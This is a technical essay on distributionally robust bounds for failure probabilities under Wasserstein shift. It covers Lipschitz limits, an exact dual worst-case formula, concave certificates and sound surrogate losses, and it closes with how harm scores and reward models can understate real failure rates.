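### Why a smooth network does not help by itself

Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, so its output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. Its failure probability can still change sharply when the input distribution shifts slightly.

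But catastrophes usually involve a threshold on some continuous quantity. A car hits a pedestrian when the distance between them reaches zero. A drug dose becomes an overdose at some number of milligrams, and a moderation system lets a harmful answer through when its harm score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. The failure indicator jumps at the threshold even though the underlying quantity is continuous. A classifier's output also jumps, because it answers with the class that has the largest score, and that class changes abruptly when two scores cross.

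Suppose the brake's overshoot rises evenly from 1 metre to 4 metres as the water deepens from 1 mm to 2 mm. At 1.66 mm the robot stops 2.98 metres past the line, and at 1.67 mm it stops 3.01 metres past it, inside the pedestrian crossing. The overshoots differ by 3 cm, but only the second is a failure. If the engineers improve the brake until its overshoot rises by only 0.03 metres per millimetre, the failure indicator still has an infinite Lipschitz constant, provided that some possible depth takes the robot past 3 metres.

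The new brake makes failures more distant. A trip with a 1-metre overshoot is at least two thirds of a millimetre from any failing depth with the old brake, and at least 67 mm with the new one. The Lipschitz bound for the indicator does not use that distance, so a guarantee that improves with the better brake has to account for it in some other way.

The jump may be partly an artefact of how failure is defined. Injuries get worse gradually as impact speed rises, so a loss that measured injury could have a finite Lipschitz constant. The theorem would then bound the expected injury, which may be the more sensible target for some systems. But it would not directly bound how often collisions happen, and safety requirements often limit how often an event may happen.

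### Control without a uniform rate

Despite the two-point example, W1 still gives some information about failure probabilities. For any fixed P, the worst-case failure probability falls towards a sensible limit as ε shrinks.

To see this, choose any distance δ > 0 and consider the mass that ends up in A under some Q in the W1 ball. Each part of it either started within δ of A or travelled at least δ. The average distance travelled is at most ε, so at most a share ε/δ of the mass can have travelled that far. Therefore

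Q(A) ≤ P(d(x, A) < δ) + ε/δ

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest failure. Setting δ = √ε makes the last term √ε, which vanishes as ε shrinks. The other term falls to the probability that d(x, A) is exactly zero. The inputs at distance zero from A are A itself and its edge, which together form the closure of A.

The limit cannot be lower than P(closure of A), because any mass on the edge of A can move into A over an arbitrarily small distance. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at least P(closure of A) for every positive ε, and it tends to exactly this value as ε tends to 0.

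#### Why A should include its edge

The edge of the failure region matters when P puts mass on it. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) gives an example. Let P put all its mass at 1/2, and let Qₙ keep half of it there and put the other half at ½(1 + 1/n). The W1 distance between P and Qₙ is 1/(4n), which is 0.00025 for n = 1000. If failure means a value strictly above 1/2, the failure probability is 0 under P and 1/2 under every Qₙ.

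Here P has all its mass at 1/2, the edge of the failure set, and the set excludes that edge. If a value of exactly 1/2 also counts as a failure, P already has failure probability 1, and no shift can raise it. With this closed failure set, the worst-case failure probability tends to P(A), the failure probability in testing, as ε shrinks to 0. For the brake, the closed version is "three metres or more" instead of "more than three metres".

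At any positive radius, the convention about the edge doesn't change the worst-case probability over a Wasserstein ball, because mass can always stop just beyond the edge. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Their proposition also includes radius zero, but there the ball contains only P, and the example with all the mass at 1/2 contradicts the proposition.

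A closed failure set also makes the mathematics easier. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) derives its exact formula for upper semicontinuous losses, and the indicator of a closed set is upper semicontinuous because it equals 1 at the edge. The convention can cause problems for unusual failure sets, though. If every input has a failure arbitrarily close to it, the closure is the whole input space, and the worst case is 1 at every positive radius, even if P gives the failures themselves probability zero.

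#### How fast the worst case falls

The Lipschitz bound limits the rise in expected loss to Lε for every P. A failure indicator has no Lipschitz constant, and no single rate holds for every P. How fast the worst-case failure probability falls as ε shrinks depends on how much of P's mass lies near the failure set. All four reference distributions in the next table give failures probability zero, so tests drawn from them would never produce one.

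| Where P has its mass | Worst case, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at distance 0.5 from A | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Evenly over distances from 0 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Over distances from 0 to 1, with density 0.1 × s^(−0.9) at distance s | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| All at distance 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The second row follows a square-root law. If P has density C next to the edge of A, moving all the mass within δ of the edge onto it shifts P by an average distance of Cδ²/2. Setting this distance equal to ε shows that a shift of size ε can move a share √(2Cε) of the mass onto the edge. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, cite a general inequality with the same value. If one of two distributions on the number line has density at most C, their probabilities of falling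 below any threshold differ by at most √(2C × W1). W1 therefore has to fall a hundredfold to reduce this limit tenfold.

Gaunt and Li warn that the inequality typically gives worse rates than the true ones. In the central limit theorem, for example, it gives an error bound that shrinks like n^(−1/4), while the real error shrinks like n^(−1/2). That example compares two particular distributions, but a W1 ball also contains the distribution that moves exactly the mass nearest the edge, and this distribution reaches the limit in the second row.

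In the third row, the density grows without limit near the edge, like s^(−a) with a = 0.9. For such densities, Gaunt and Li prove a bound that shrinks like W1 to the power (1 − a)/(2 − a), which is 1/11 here. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore requires W1 to be 10¹¹ times smaller. As a approaches 1, the power approaches zero, so the bound can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

Machine-learning researchers have used the square-root law in conformal prediction, which turns a model's single prediction into a set of plausible answers by accepting every answer whose error score is below a threshold. The threshold is chosen from past data so that the set contains the truth with, say, 90 per cent probability. In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) show that a shift changes this probability by at most √(2LW), where W is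 the W1 distance between the old and new score distributions and L is a bound on the density of the old scores, not a Lipschitz constant. With a density of at most 2 and a score shift of 0.01, the bound is 0.2, so the probability could fall from 90 to 70 per cent.

The analysis does use the smoothness of the score. If only the inputs shift, the scores move by at most the score's Lipschitz constant times the distance the inputs move. But this product appears under the square root, and the bound still needs the density assumption.

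### Two senses of "vacuous"

In one sense, a bound is vacuous when it is infinite, or at least 1 for a probability, and so excludes nothing. Gaunt and Li call a bound of 1 or more on a difference in probabilities uninformative. The Lipschitz bound for a failure indicator is vacuous in this sense, and so is the allowed rise of 2.5 for the sigmoid with k = 1000. The true worst case for that sigmoid is about 0.02, so its bound is vacuous because of the method.

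*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) avoids this problem by measuring shift with the Hellinger distance. This distance compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs, so jumps in the loss don't matter. The paper claims the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Hellinger distance has the same drawback as total variation distance. In the two-point example, P and Q share no inputs, so they are as far apart as possible for every t.

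In the other situation, the bound is finite and below 1 but far above any acceptable risk. If a regulator tolerates one failure in a million trips, a worst case of 0.02 is 20,000 times the tolerable level, though it does exclude a failure probability of 0.03. A better proof cannot lower it, because the W1 ball contains a distribution that fails 2 per cent of the time. Testers can lower it only by shrinking the ball, showing that the inputs lie further from failure, or adding assumptions that rule that distribution out. To meet the regulator's limit, the radius would have to be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ with all the mass at distance 0.5, or at most 5 × 10⁻¹³ with the mass spread evenly up to the edge.

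## The exact worst-case failure probability

When all the mass lay at distance 0.5 from failure and the transport radius was 0.01, the worst-case failure probability was exactly 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The same reasoning applies to every reference distribution P. An input x becomes a failure only if it is moved at least d(x, A), its distance to the failure set A, so for a given radius the worst-case failure probability depends only on how much of P's mass lies at each distance from A.

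### Moving the nearest inputs first

Suppose a system never fails under P. One per cent of its test inputs lie at distance 0.1 from A, 9 per cent at distance 0.5 and 90 per cent at distance 2. The transport radius ε is 0.01.

To cause as many failures as possible, an adversary should move the inputs closest to A first, because they use the least budget per unit of mass. Moving all the mass at distance 0.1 onto A uses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the budget. The remaining 0.009 is enough to move a mass of 0.009/0.5 = 0.018 from distance 0.5, which leaves nothing for the inputs at distance 2. The failure probability rises from 0 to 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028.

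With a thousand test inputs, the budget is a total distance of 10. Moving the ten closest inputs uses 1 of it, and the remaining 9 moves eighteen of the ninety inputs at distance 0.5, so 28 inputs fail. If ε were 0.0102, the extra 0.2 would move only two fifths of the next input's mass. Gao and Kleywegt prove a general version of this. If P consists of N samples and a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that sends each sample to a single place, except for at most one sample, whose mass is split between two places.

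To see that no other plan produces more failures, take any Q in the W1 ball and the cheapest coupling of P and Q. Let s(x) be the share of the mass at x that ends up in A. Then

Q(A) = E_P[s(x)] and E_P[s(x)·d(x, A)] ≤ ε

The adversary maximizes the first average while keeping the second within its limit. This is like choosing items of equal value for a bag with a weight limit, where the best strategy is to take the lightest items first.

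Let G(p) be the total distance, weighted by mass, needed to move the share p of the mass nearest to A onto A. In the example, G(0.01) = 0.001, G(0.028) = 0.01 and G(1) = 1.846. The worst-case failure probability is the largest p, up to 1, for which G(p) ≤ ε. Mass already in A has distance zero, so it counts towards p without increasing G(p).

The worst-case distribution puts all the moved mass on the edge of A, which would take an adversary who knows exactly where the failures are. A drift that moved every input by 0.01 would stay within the ball but cause no failures, because the closest inputs start 0.1 away. The worst-case probability of 0.028 is an upper bound for every drift within the ball and may be far above the failure probability under an ordinary drift.

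### The dual formula

The greedy plan shows that a failure probability of 0.028 can occur. A second formula reaches the same number from above:

worst-case failure probability = min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λε + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ·d(x, A))] )

This is the general formula with the multiplier λ, applied to the failure indicator. If the adversary incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance, it has only two sensible options for a safe input. It can leave the input in place and gain 0, or move it to the nearest failure and gain 1 − λ·d(x, A). The maximum in the formula is the larger of these two gains.

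The proof that every λ gives a valid upper bound takes one inequality. For any inputs x and x′,

(failure indicator at x′) ≤ λ·d(x, x′) + max(0, 1 − λ·d(x, A))

If x′ is safe, the left side is 0 and the right side cannot be negative. If x′ is a failure, then d(x, x′) is at least d(x, A), so the right side is at least λ·d(x, A) + 1 − λ·d(x, A) = 1. Averaging both sides over the cheapest coupling of P and Q gives

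Q(A) ≤ λε + E_P[max(0, 1 − λ·d(x, A))]

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* proves the easy half of its duality theorem in the same way. For the running example, the bound depends on λ as follows.

| λ | λε | Expectation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

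The best λ is 2, the reciprocal of 0.5, which is the distance at which the adversary's budget runs out. This is no coincidence. Let t be the distance at which the budget runs out for some P and ε, so that the greedy plan moves all the mass closer than t and perhaps some of the mass at t. With λ = 1/t, the dual expression is

P(d(x, A) < t) + (ε − cost of moving all the mass closer than t)/t

The fraction is the share of the mass at distance t that the remaining budget can move, so the whole expression equals the failure probability under the greedy plan. Because the expression is also an upper bound on the failure probability of any shift within the budget, it is the exact worst case. If the budget is large enough to move all the mass into the failure region, λ = 0 gives the worst-case probability, 1.

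The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst-case failure probability increases with the radius. At ε = 0.01, raising the radius by 0.001 raises this probability by 0.002.

The dual improves on the cruder bound Q(A) ≤ P(d(x, A) < δ) + ε/δ. For the running example, the best choice is δ = 0.5, which gives 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. This is 0.002 above the dual's value because the cruder bound counts the inputs at distance 0.1 as failures without subtracting from ε the transport needed to move them into A. The dual accounts for that transport by replacing the step with the ramp max(0, 1 − λ·d(x, A)), which falls from 1 on A to 0 at distance 1/λ.

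### When the formula holds

The greedy argument assumes that every input has a nearest failure. This is true for closed failure sets in ordinary finite-dimensional space. In more general spaces, there may be failures at distances approaching d(x, A) but none at exactly that distance, and proving the formula then requires a separate theorem.

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* proves a duality theorem for any complete metric space that has a countable dense subset, and for any reference distribution P. The loss must be upper semicontinuous and have a finite average under P. A failure indicator is upper semicontinuous when A is closed, and its average is finite because it never exceeds 1. Gao and Kleywegt prove a very similar theorem that also requires the loss not to grow too fast at great distances, which is true of any bounded loss. They also show that some λ attains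 the minimum.

The first of these papers objects that Gao and Kleywegt's proof seems to assume that closed balls are compact, which is false in infinite-dimensional spaces. The objection matters when each input is the whole history of a process, but not when it is an image or a sensor reading. In one of the paper's applications, an insurer wants to know the probability that its reserves ever run out. The insurer can use Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement, as its reference distribution because the calculations are easy. The formula then bounds the ruin probability for every process within the radius, and any coupling of the real reserves with the Brownian model gives an upper bound on the distance between them.

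The paper's theorem also allows costs that are not distances. If the brake's engineers think roads are more likely to get wetter than drier, they can assign a lower cost to adding a millimetre of water than to removing one, and replace d(x, A) with the least cost of moving x into A.

At any positive radius, the formula also holds when A excludes its edge.

The larger practical difficulty is finding d(x, A), but bounds on it are still useful. Replacing each distance with a lower bound can only raise the dual expression, so the result is still a valid guarantee. A score with a known Lipschitz constant can supply these lower bounds. A search that finds a failing input near x gives an upper bound on d(x, A), and using upper bounds in the formula yields a failure probability that some distribution in the ball reaches.

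Suppose that, in the running example, the testers can prove only half of each true distance and their searches find failures only at twice each true distance. The lower bounds on the distances, 0.05, 0.25 and 1, give a worst case of at most 0.01 + 0.0095/0.25 = 0.048. The upper bounds, 0.2, 1 and 4, give a worst case of at least 0.01 + 0.008/1 = 0.018. The true worst case, 0.028, lies between these values, and the gap between them comes from uncertainty about the distances, not from the theorem.

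### Keeping the worst case below a tolerance

Engineers often start from a tolerance α, such as a failure probability of one per cent, and ask whether a design meets it. In chance-constrained optimization, a decision must satisfy a requirement with probability at least 1 − α. In the distributionally robust version, this must hold for every distribution in a ball.

The function G gives the condition directly. The worst-case failure probability is at most α exactly when moving the nearest share α of the mass onto A costs at least ε:

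G(α) ≥ ε

In the running example, with α = 0.05, moving the nearest 5 per cent of inputs to failure takes a Wasserstein shift of 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.021. This is more than 0.01, so the system passes. With α = 0.02 the shift needed is 0.006, so the system fails. The shift needed is exactly 0.01 at α = 0.028.

Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, derives the condition from the dual formula. The worst case is at most α if some λ > 0 makes the dual expression at most α. Dividing by λ and writing γ for 1/λ turns this into

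αγ − E_P[max(0, γ − d(x, A))] ≥ ε for some γ > 0

The left side is largest when γ is the greatest distance among the nearest share α of inputs, and it then equals G(α). For α = 0.05, γ = 0.5 gives 0.025 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.021, as before.

Dividing by α shows that the mean distance to failure among the fraction α of inputs closest to failure must be at least ε/α. For α = 0.05, the mean is 0.42, above the required 0.2. This mean is a conditional value at risk with closeness to failure as the loss.

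Xie's constraints are linear, so the distances are easy to compute. The distance to a violation is the slack divided by the dual norm of the coefficients. If a system fails when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeds 10, the input (1, 1) has a slack of 3. Its distance to failure is 3/5 = 0.6 in straight-line distance, 0.75 if distance is the sum of the coordinate changes and about 0.43 if it is the largest coordinate change. With several constraints, the distance to failure is the smallest of the distances to each violation.

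In Xie's setting, a violation means strictly exceeding a limit, so the violation set is open and its indicator isn't upper semicontinuous, contrary to what the proof claims. The theorem still holds because the radius is positive. Xie also lets inputs lie anywhere in space, including places that real inputs cannot reach, which can make d(x, A) too small and the guarantee more conservative than necessary. Xie addresses this by tuning the radius with cross-validation, which suits sampling error but not drift.

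Checking a finished system is easy once we know the distances, because we just sort them and add up the smallest. Choosing a system that meets the condition is much harder, since every change to the design changes all the distances. Xie cites a proof that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, and rewrites the problem as an optimization with one binary variable per sample. *Non-Convex Robust Hypothesis Testing using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2024) solves a related problem exactly: finding the detector that decides which of two distributions a sample came from with the lowest worst-case error probability. Its ball uses the Sinkhorn discrepancy, a transport cost with an added penalty on couplings that concentrate the mass. On a synthetic dataset with a training size of 20, the exact solution took 264 seconds.

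*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that training a classifier under such a constraint amounts to optimizing the conditional value at risk of the distance to misclassification. The training pushes the closest share α of examples as far from the decision boundary as it can. If α is so small that it covers a single example, the training maximizes the distance of the closest example, as a maximum-margin classifier does, and the paper explores this link.

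### How the worst case grows with the radius

In the running example, the worst case is a sequence of straight lines as ε grows.

| Transport radius | Worst-case failure probability | Slope up to this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 2 |
| 0.046 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.5 |
| 1.846 | 1 | 0.5 |

At each radius, the slope is 1/t, where t is the distance from the failure region of the inputs that the adversary is currently moving. The adversary moves the closest inputs first, so t never decreases as the radius grows, and the curve is concave. Doubling the radius therefore at most doubles the rise in failure probability. For instance, if testers know only that the rise is 0.028 at a radius of 0.01, they can conclude that it is at most 0.056 at 0.02, where the actual rise is 0.048.

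#### A gap around the failure set

The slope at ε = 0 depends on the closest inputs outside A. Let d_min be the width of the gap around A, the largest distance such that P puts no mass outside A closer than that. Setting λ = 1/d_min in the dual formula gives

worst-case failure probability ≤ P(A) + ε/d_min

This bound holds for every ε. If P has some mass at exactly d_min, the bound is an equality until the adversary has moved all of that mass, which happens at ε = 0.001 in the running example. The formula has the same form as the Lipschitz bound, with 1/d_min in place of the infinite constant. The indicator jumps at the edge of the failure region, but a safe test input must move at least d_min to become a failure, so the indicator rises by at most 1/d_min per unit of distance moved.

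#### Mass right up to the edge

If P puts mass arbitrarily close to A, d_min is zero and the slope at ε = 0 is infinite. If the distance d(x, A) has density f₀ near zero, the square-root law gives a rise in worst-case failure probability of about √(2f₀ε) for small ε, and the slope at radius ε is about √(f₀/(2ε)). With f₀ = 1, the slope is 7.1 at a radius of 0.01 and 707 at a radius of 0.000001. The worst-case failure probability therefore rises most per unit of radius when the shift is small.

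A finite test sample always has a gap, even when P has none. Suppose a thousand test inputs lie at distances 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, roughly as a sample with f₀ = 1 would. The sample's d_min is 0.001, so its curve starts with a slope of 1000. That slope lasts only until ε reaches 0.000001, when the adversary has moved the closest input, and the curve then follows the square-root law closely. The gap of 0.001 comes from the finite sample and not from P, because a larger sample would contain closer inputs.

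The square root also affects how large a radius to choose when the ball is meant to cover sampling error. For smooth losses, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The worst-case loss over that ball bounds the true loss up to a smaller error term. The penalty is proportional to the radius, so it shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error of an average. For a failure indicator, the same radius adds a penalty that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With 10,000 samples, a radius of 0.01 and f₀ = 1, the penalty is 0.141, while the standard error of a measured failure rate is at most 0.005. A radius of 1/n, or 0.0001, still adds 0.014. A developer worried only about sampling error can therefore consider a much smaller radius than for a smooth loss.

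#### Density at the boundary as a penalty

Wang and colleagues use the growth law to explain how robust training affects a detector. Following earlier work on yes-or-no losses, they write the worst-case error probability as the ordinary error probability plus a penalty that increases with the density of inputs at the decision boundary.

With W1, the penalty is the square-root term. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 1 per cent of test inputs, so ordinary testing would rate them equal, but the density of inputs just outside the failure set is 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second. At ε = 0.0001, the failure probability can rise by 0.01 for the first and 0.002 for the second, so their worst cases are about 2 and 1.2 per cent.

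Wang and colleagues use a squared-distance cost, which weights long moves more heavily, and their penalty is proportional to the density and the radius, each raised to the power 2/3. The greedy argument gives the same result if the radius limits the root-mean-square distance. But they define the radius as a limit on the mean squared distance, so its power should be 1/3.

Their formula also uses the density just inside the error region A, but the adversary moves mass in from just outside it. The two densities agree if the density of P is continuous across the boundary. If the system never fails under P, however, there is no mass inside A, so the formula as written gives no penalty, even if a large share of the inputs lies right next to A.

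### Concave certificates

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives another bound that needs no Lipschitz constant. The growth rate of the loss at a test input is the largest rise in loss from moving that input by at most a distance t. Chu takes the maximum of these growth rates over all test inputs, then the lowest concave curve on or above that maximum. Over the W1 ball, the expected loss rises by at most the height of this curve at t = ε.

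The proof starts from the fact that moving mass a distance t raises its loss by at most the curve's height at t. Because the curve is concave, its average height over all the distances moved is at most its height at the average distance, which is itself at most ε. The usual Lipschitz bound is a special case, because for an L-Lipschitz loss the line Lt is a concave curve that lies on or above the growth rate.

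This can be a large improvement for a steep continuous loss. For the sigmoid with k = 1000, all the mass at −0.5 and ε = 0.01, the Lipschitz bound on the rise in expected loss was 2.5. Chu's curve starts as a straight line from the origin that just touches the growth rate, and its height at this ε is the true worst-case rise, 0.0197.

For a failure indicator, the growth rate at a safe input is a step from 0 to 1 at t = d(x, A). In the running example, the step at t = 0.1 is at least as high as the others at every t. The lowest concave curve above it rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.1, then stays flat. At t = ε = 0.01 its height is 0.1, the same as the dual bound with λ = 10.

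The exact worst-case failure probability is 0.028, so the certificate is more than three times too large. This is because the maximum over test inputs gives every input the growth rate of the one closest to the failure region. A budget of 0.01 is enough to move 10 per cent of the mass a distance of 0.1, but only 1 per cent of the mass is that close. The sigmoid example does not have this error because all its mass starts at the same point.

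Chu also gives a lower bound, which is too small for the opposite reason. It corresponds to an adversary who allots the same budget of ε to every input and uses it to move a share ε/d(x, A) of that input's mass onto A. In the running example, this gives

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0073

Nine tenths of the budget goes to the inputs at distance 2, where each unit buys the fewest failures.

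Chu uses the two bounds to get a sufficient and a necessary condition for a classifier to keep its worst-case error within a tolerance. The classifier passes if the upper bound is below the tolerance and fails if the lower bound is above it. In the running example, the bounds are inconclusive for any tolerance between 0.0073 and 0.1, but the exact formula gives a worst-case error of 0.028, which can be compared directly with the tolerance.

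More test data can make the certificate looser. For the thousand evenly spaced inputs and ε = 0.0001, the certificate is 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, while the exact worst case is about 0.014. With ten thousand evenly spaced inputs, the closest lies at 0.0001, so the certificate is 1, a trivial bound on a probability. The exact worst case is still about 0.014.

When the distances to failure are known, the exact formula is therefore the better choice, since it needs nothing else. Chu's method is more useful for continuous losses on deep networks, where the exact worst case is usually infeasible to compute. Chu replaces the exact curve with a looser concave one, the adversarial score, and builds it layer by layer. For many layers, including the sigmoid and softmax, the score is strictly below the Lipschitz constant times the distance moved.

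## Smooth surrogate losses that sit above the indicator

A surrogate loss is a continuous function s that stands in for the failure indicator. It is sound for a guarantee only if it is never below the indicator, which means that s(x) is at least 1 on every failing input and at least 0 on every other input. If s also has a finite Lipschitz constant L_s, then

Q(A) ≤ E_Q[s(x)] ≤ E_P[s(x)] + L_s·ε

The first inequality follows from soundness, and the second is the Lipschitz bound applied to s. The right-hand side contains no infinite constant, and testers can estimate E_P[s(x)] from the tests they already run.

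### The ramp loss

The ramp loss of width γ is 1 on the failure set and falls linearly to 0 at distance γ from it:

ramp(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x, A)/γ)

By the triangle inequality, moving an input by some distance changes its distance to the nearest failure by no more than that. The ramp therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/γ, and

Q(A) ≤ E_P[ramp(x)] + ε/γ

Widening the ramp makes it less steep, which reduces the term ε/γ, but it also counts more near misses as partial failures, which raises the average under P. In the running example, widths of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 give bounds of 0.1, 0.028 and 0.082. At width 0.1 the whole bound comes from ε/γ, and at width 2 nearly all of it comes from near misses.

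The middle value is the exact worst case. Substituting λ for 1/γ turns the ramp bound into the dual expression, so the smallest ramp bound over all widths is always exact. The Lipschitz bound is tight here because the adversary moves mass only from inputs within γ of failure. The ramp rises at its full slope throughout each move, and the mass left in place has zero ramp loss.

The ramp is the lowest sound surrogate with a given Lipschitz constant, so no other sound surrogate with that constant gives a smaller bound. Suppose s is a sound surrogate with Lipschitz constant 1/γ. It is at least 1 on A, so at distance r from a failing input it is at least 1 − r/γ. It is also never negative, so it is at least as large as the ramp everywhere.

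The Lipschitz bound works for failure probabilities when applied to a Lipschitz surrogate that sits above the indicator. Testers need to know the distance d(x, A) only at the test inputs, and proven lower bounds on it are enough.

#### Estimating the average from samples

The average ramp loss equals the share of inputs within distance t of failure, averaged over all t from 0 to γ. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the sampling error in all those shares at once, and therefore in their average. With 10,000 independent test inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the true average ramp loss exceeds the measured one by at most 0.012, for any γ and any input dimension. Testers can therefore add 0.012 to the bound to cover sampling error and use the transport radius only for drift.

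An extra 0.012 is large when failures are rare. If testers fix the width γ in advance and none of the 10,000 inputs lies within γ of failure, then with the same confidence, at most 0.0003 of P's probability lies that close. The average ramp loss is therefore at most 0.0003.

### Hinge, sigmoid, cross-entropy and squared losses

Developers rarely train with the ramp loss, so it helps to know what the losses they use can guarantee. For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, let t be the score multiplied by the correct label. Then t is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, negative if the answer is wrong. Labels stay fixed as inputs move.

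Each row of the table uses a standard loss with t multiplied by a steepness k, which is chosen to give the smallest bound. The first column of results uses the running example. The other two replace 0.5 per cent of the inputs at distance 2 with inputs on the wrong side of the boundary, 1 unit past it in one column and 10 units past it in the other.

| Surrogate, with u = kt | Lipschitz constant | No errors under P | 0.5% wrong by 1 | 0.5% wrong by 10 |
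|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 1 − u, kept between 0 and 1 | k | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − u) | k | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.112 |
| Smooth hinge, doubled | 2k | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| Sigmoid, doubled: 2/(1 + eᵘ) | k/2 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 | 1.44k | 0.080 | 0.102 | 0.244 |
| Squared hinge: max(0, 1 − u)² | infinite | none | none | none |

The ramp row gives the true worst cases.

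The hinge has the same slope as the ramp and equals it on every correct answer, so the two bounds agree when P contains no errors. On the wrong side of the boundary the hinge keeps rising, so an input 10 units past the boundary counts as 21 failures at the steepness that suits the other inputs. The best compromise is a much shallower hinge, but it counts most of the correct answers near the boundary as partial failures. Every convex surrogate that decreases with t has this problem, because a convex function that falls anywhere must keep growing in the other direction. Developers accept this because convex losses are much easier to minimize.

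For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the hinge and the logistic loss as convex approximations of the misclassification indicator, but only the hinge stays at or above the indicator without rescaling. The logistic loss is ln 2, about 0.69, at the boundary and does not reach 1 until t = −0.54, so a narrow error counts as less than one failure. Dividing by ln 2 fixes this and raises the slope by 44 per cent. In the earlier logistic example, the expected loss was 0.25 under P and at most 0.31 in the W1 ball. Dividing these values by ln 2 bounds the misclassification probability by 0.36 under P and 0.45 in the ball, and most of the looseness in the second bound is present even without shift.

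The smooth hinge in the table, also from Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, replaces the corner of the hinge with a curve so that its slope changes continuously. Both it and the sigmoid equal ½ at the boundary, so they must be doubled to sit above the indicator. The sigmoid does well on errors far from the boundary because it levels off, although after doubling it does so at 2 rather than 1. Capping it at 1 would lower the values in the last two columns by another 0.005.

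Squared losses have no finite Lipschitz bound because their slope grows without limit, and their worst expected loss over a W1 ball is also infinite. An adversary who moves a share q of the mass a distance ε/q past the boundary adds roughly k²ε²/q to the expected squared hinge, which grows without limit as q shrinks. The bound becomes finite if inputs can lie only a limited distance from the boundary. In the running example, it is 0.118 for a limit of 10 units and 0.40 for a limit of 100 units. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear with slope δ beyond that, shows the same effect in regression. In the robust training problem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, its penalty is proportional to δ, so the penalty grows without limit as δ goes to infinity and the Huber loss becomes the squared loss.

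### Surrogates that give no guarantee

If a surrogate falls below 1 on some failure, a bound on its expected value may not bound the failure probability. It is easy to make this mistake with the sigmoid, which looks like a smoothed step. Without the doubling, the best sigmoid "bound" for the running example is 0.023, which is below the true worst case of 0.028.

That error is a known factor of two, but learned scores are harder to correct. Many developers test language models with a harm score, a number between 0 and 1 that another model assigns to each answer, or with a reward model, which predicts how highly human raters would rate an answer. If such a score has a known Lipschitz constant, the Lipschitz bound limits how far its average can rise under drift.

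A bound on the average harm score does not limit how often real harm occurs. Suppose P puts all its mass on one harmless input with a harm score of 0, and a harmful input at distance 0.02 also scores 0, perhaps because the harm appears in a language the scoring model handles poorly. With ε = 0.01, half the mass can move to the harmful input. The failure probability then rises from 0 to 0.5, while the average score stays at 0 and its bound still holds.

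A score becomes a sound surrogate if every real failure provably scores at least some floor c > 0. Dividing the score by c then puts it above the indicator, but also multiplies its average and its Lipschitz constant by 1/c, so a floor of 0.05 makes the bound twenty times larger. The floor must hold for all failures, including undiscovered ones, so the lowest score among known failures is only an estimate of it. A reward model's scores need a decreasing transformation first, because high scores are good and may have no upper limit.

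### From a mean score to a threshold probability

Sometimes the failure is by definition a score above a threshold, as when a moderation system blocks every answer that scores 0.9 or more. The score then cannot miss a failure, and Markov's inequality converts its mean into a probability. For any score s that is never negative and any threshold a > 0,

Q(s(x) ≥ a) ≤ E_Q[s(x)]/a ≤ (E_P[s(x)] + Lε)/a

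Markov's inequality also uses a surrogate, s/a, which is at least 1 wherever s is at least a. The bound is exact only if every score is either 0 or a.

Real scores are not like that, and the inequality is very weak for rare events. Suppose that ordinary answers score 0.01 and one answer in a million scores 0.9. The mean score is about 0.01, so even with no shift the bound on the probability of reaching 0.9 is 0.011, which is 11,000 times the true value. Certifying a probability of one in a million this way would require a mean score below 9 × 10⁻⁷, far less than the 0.01 that a harmless answer scores.

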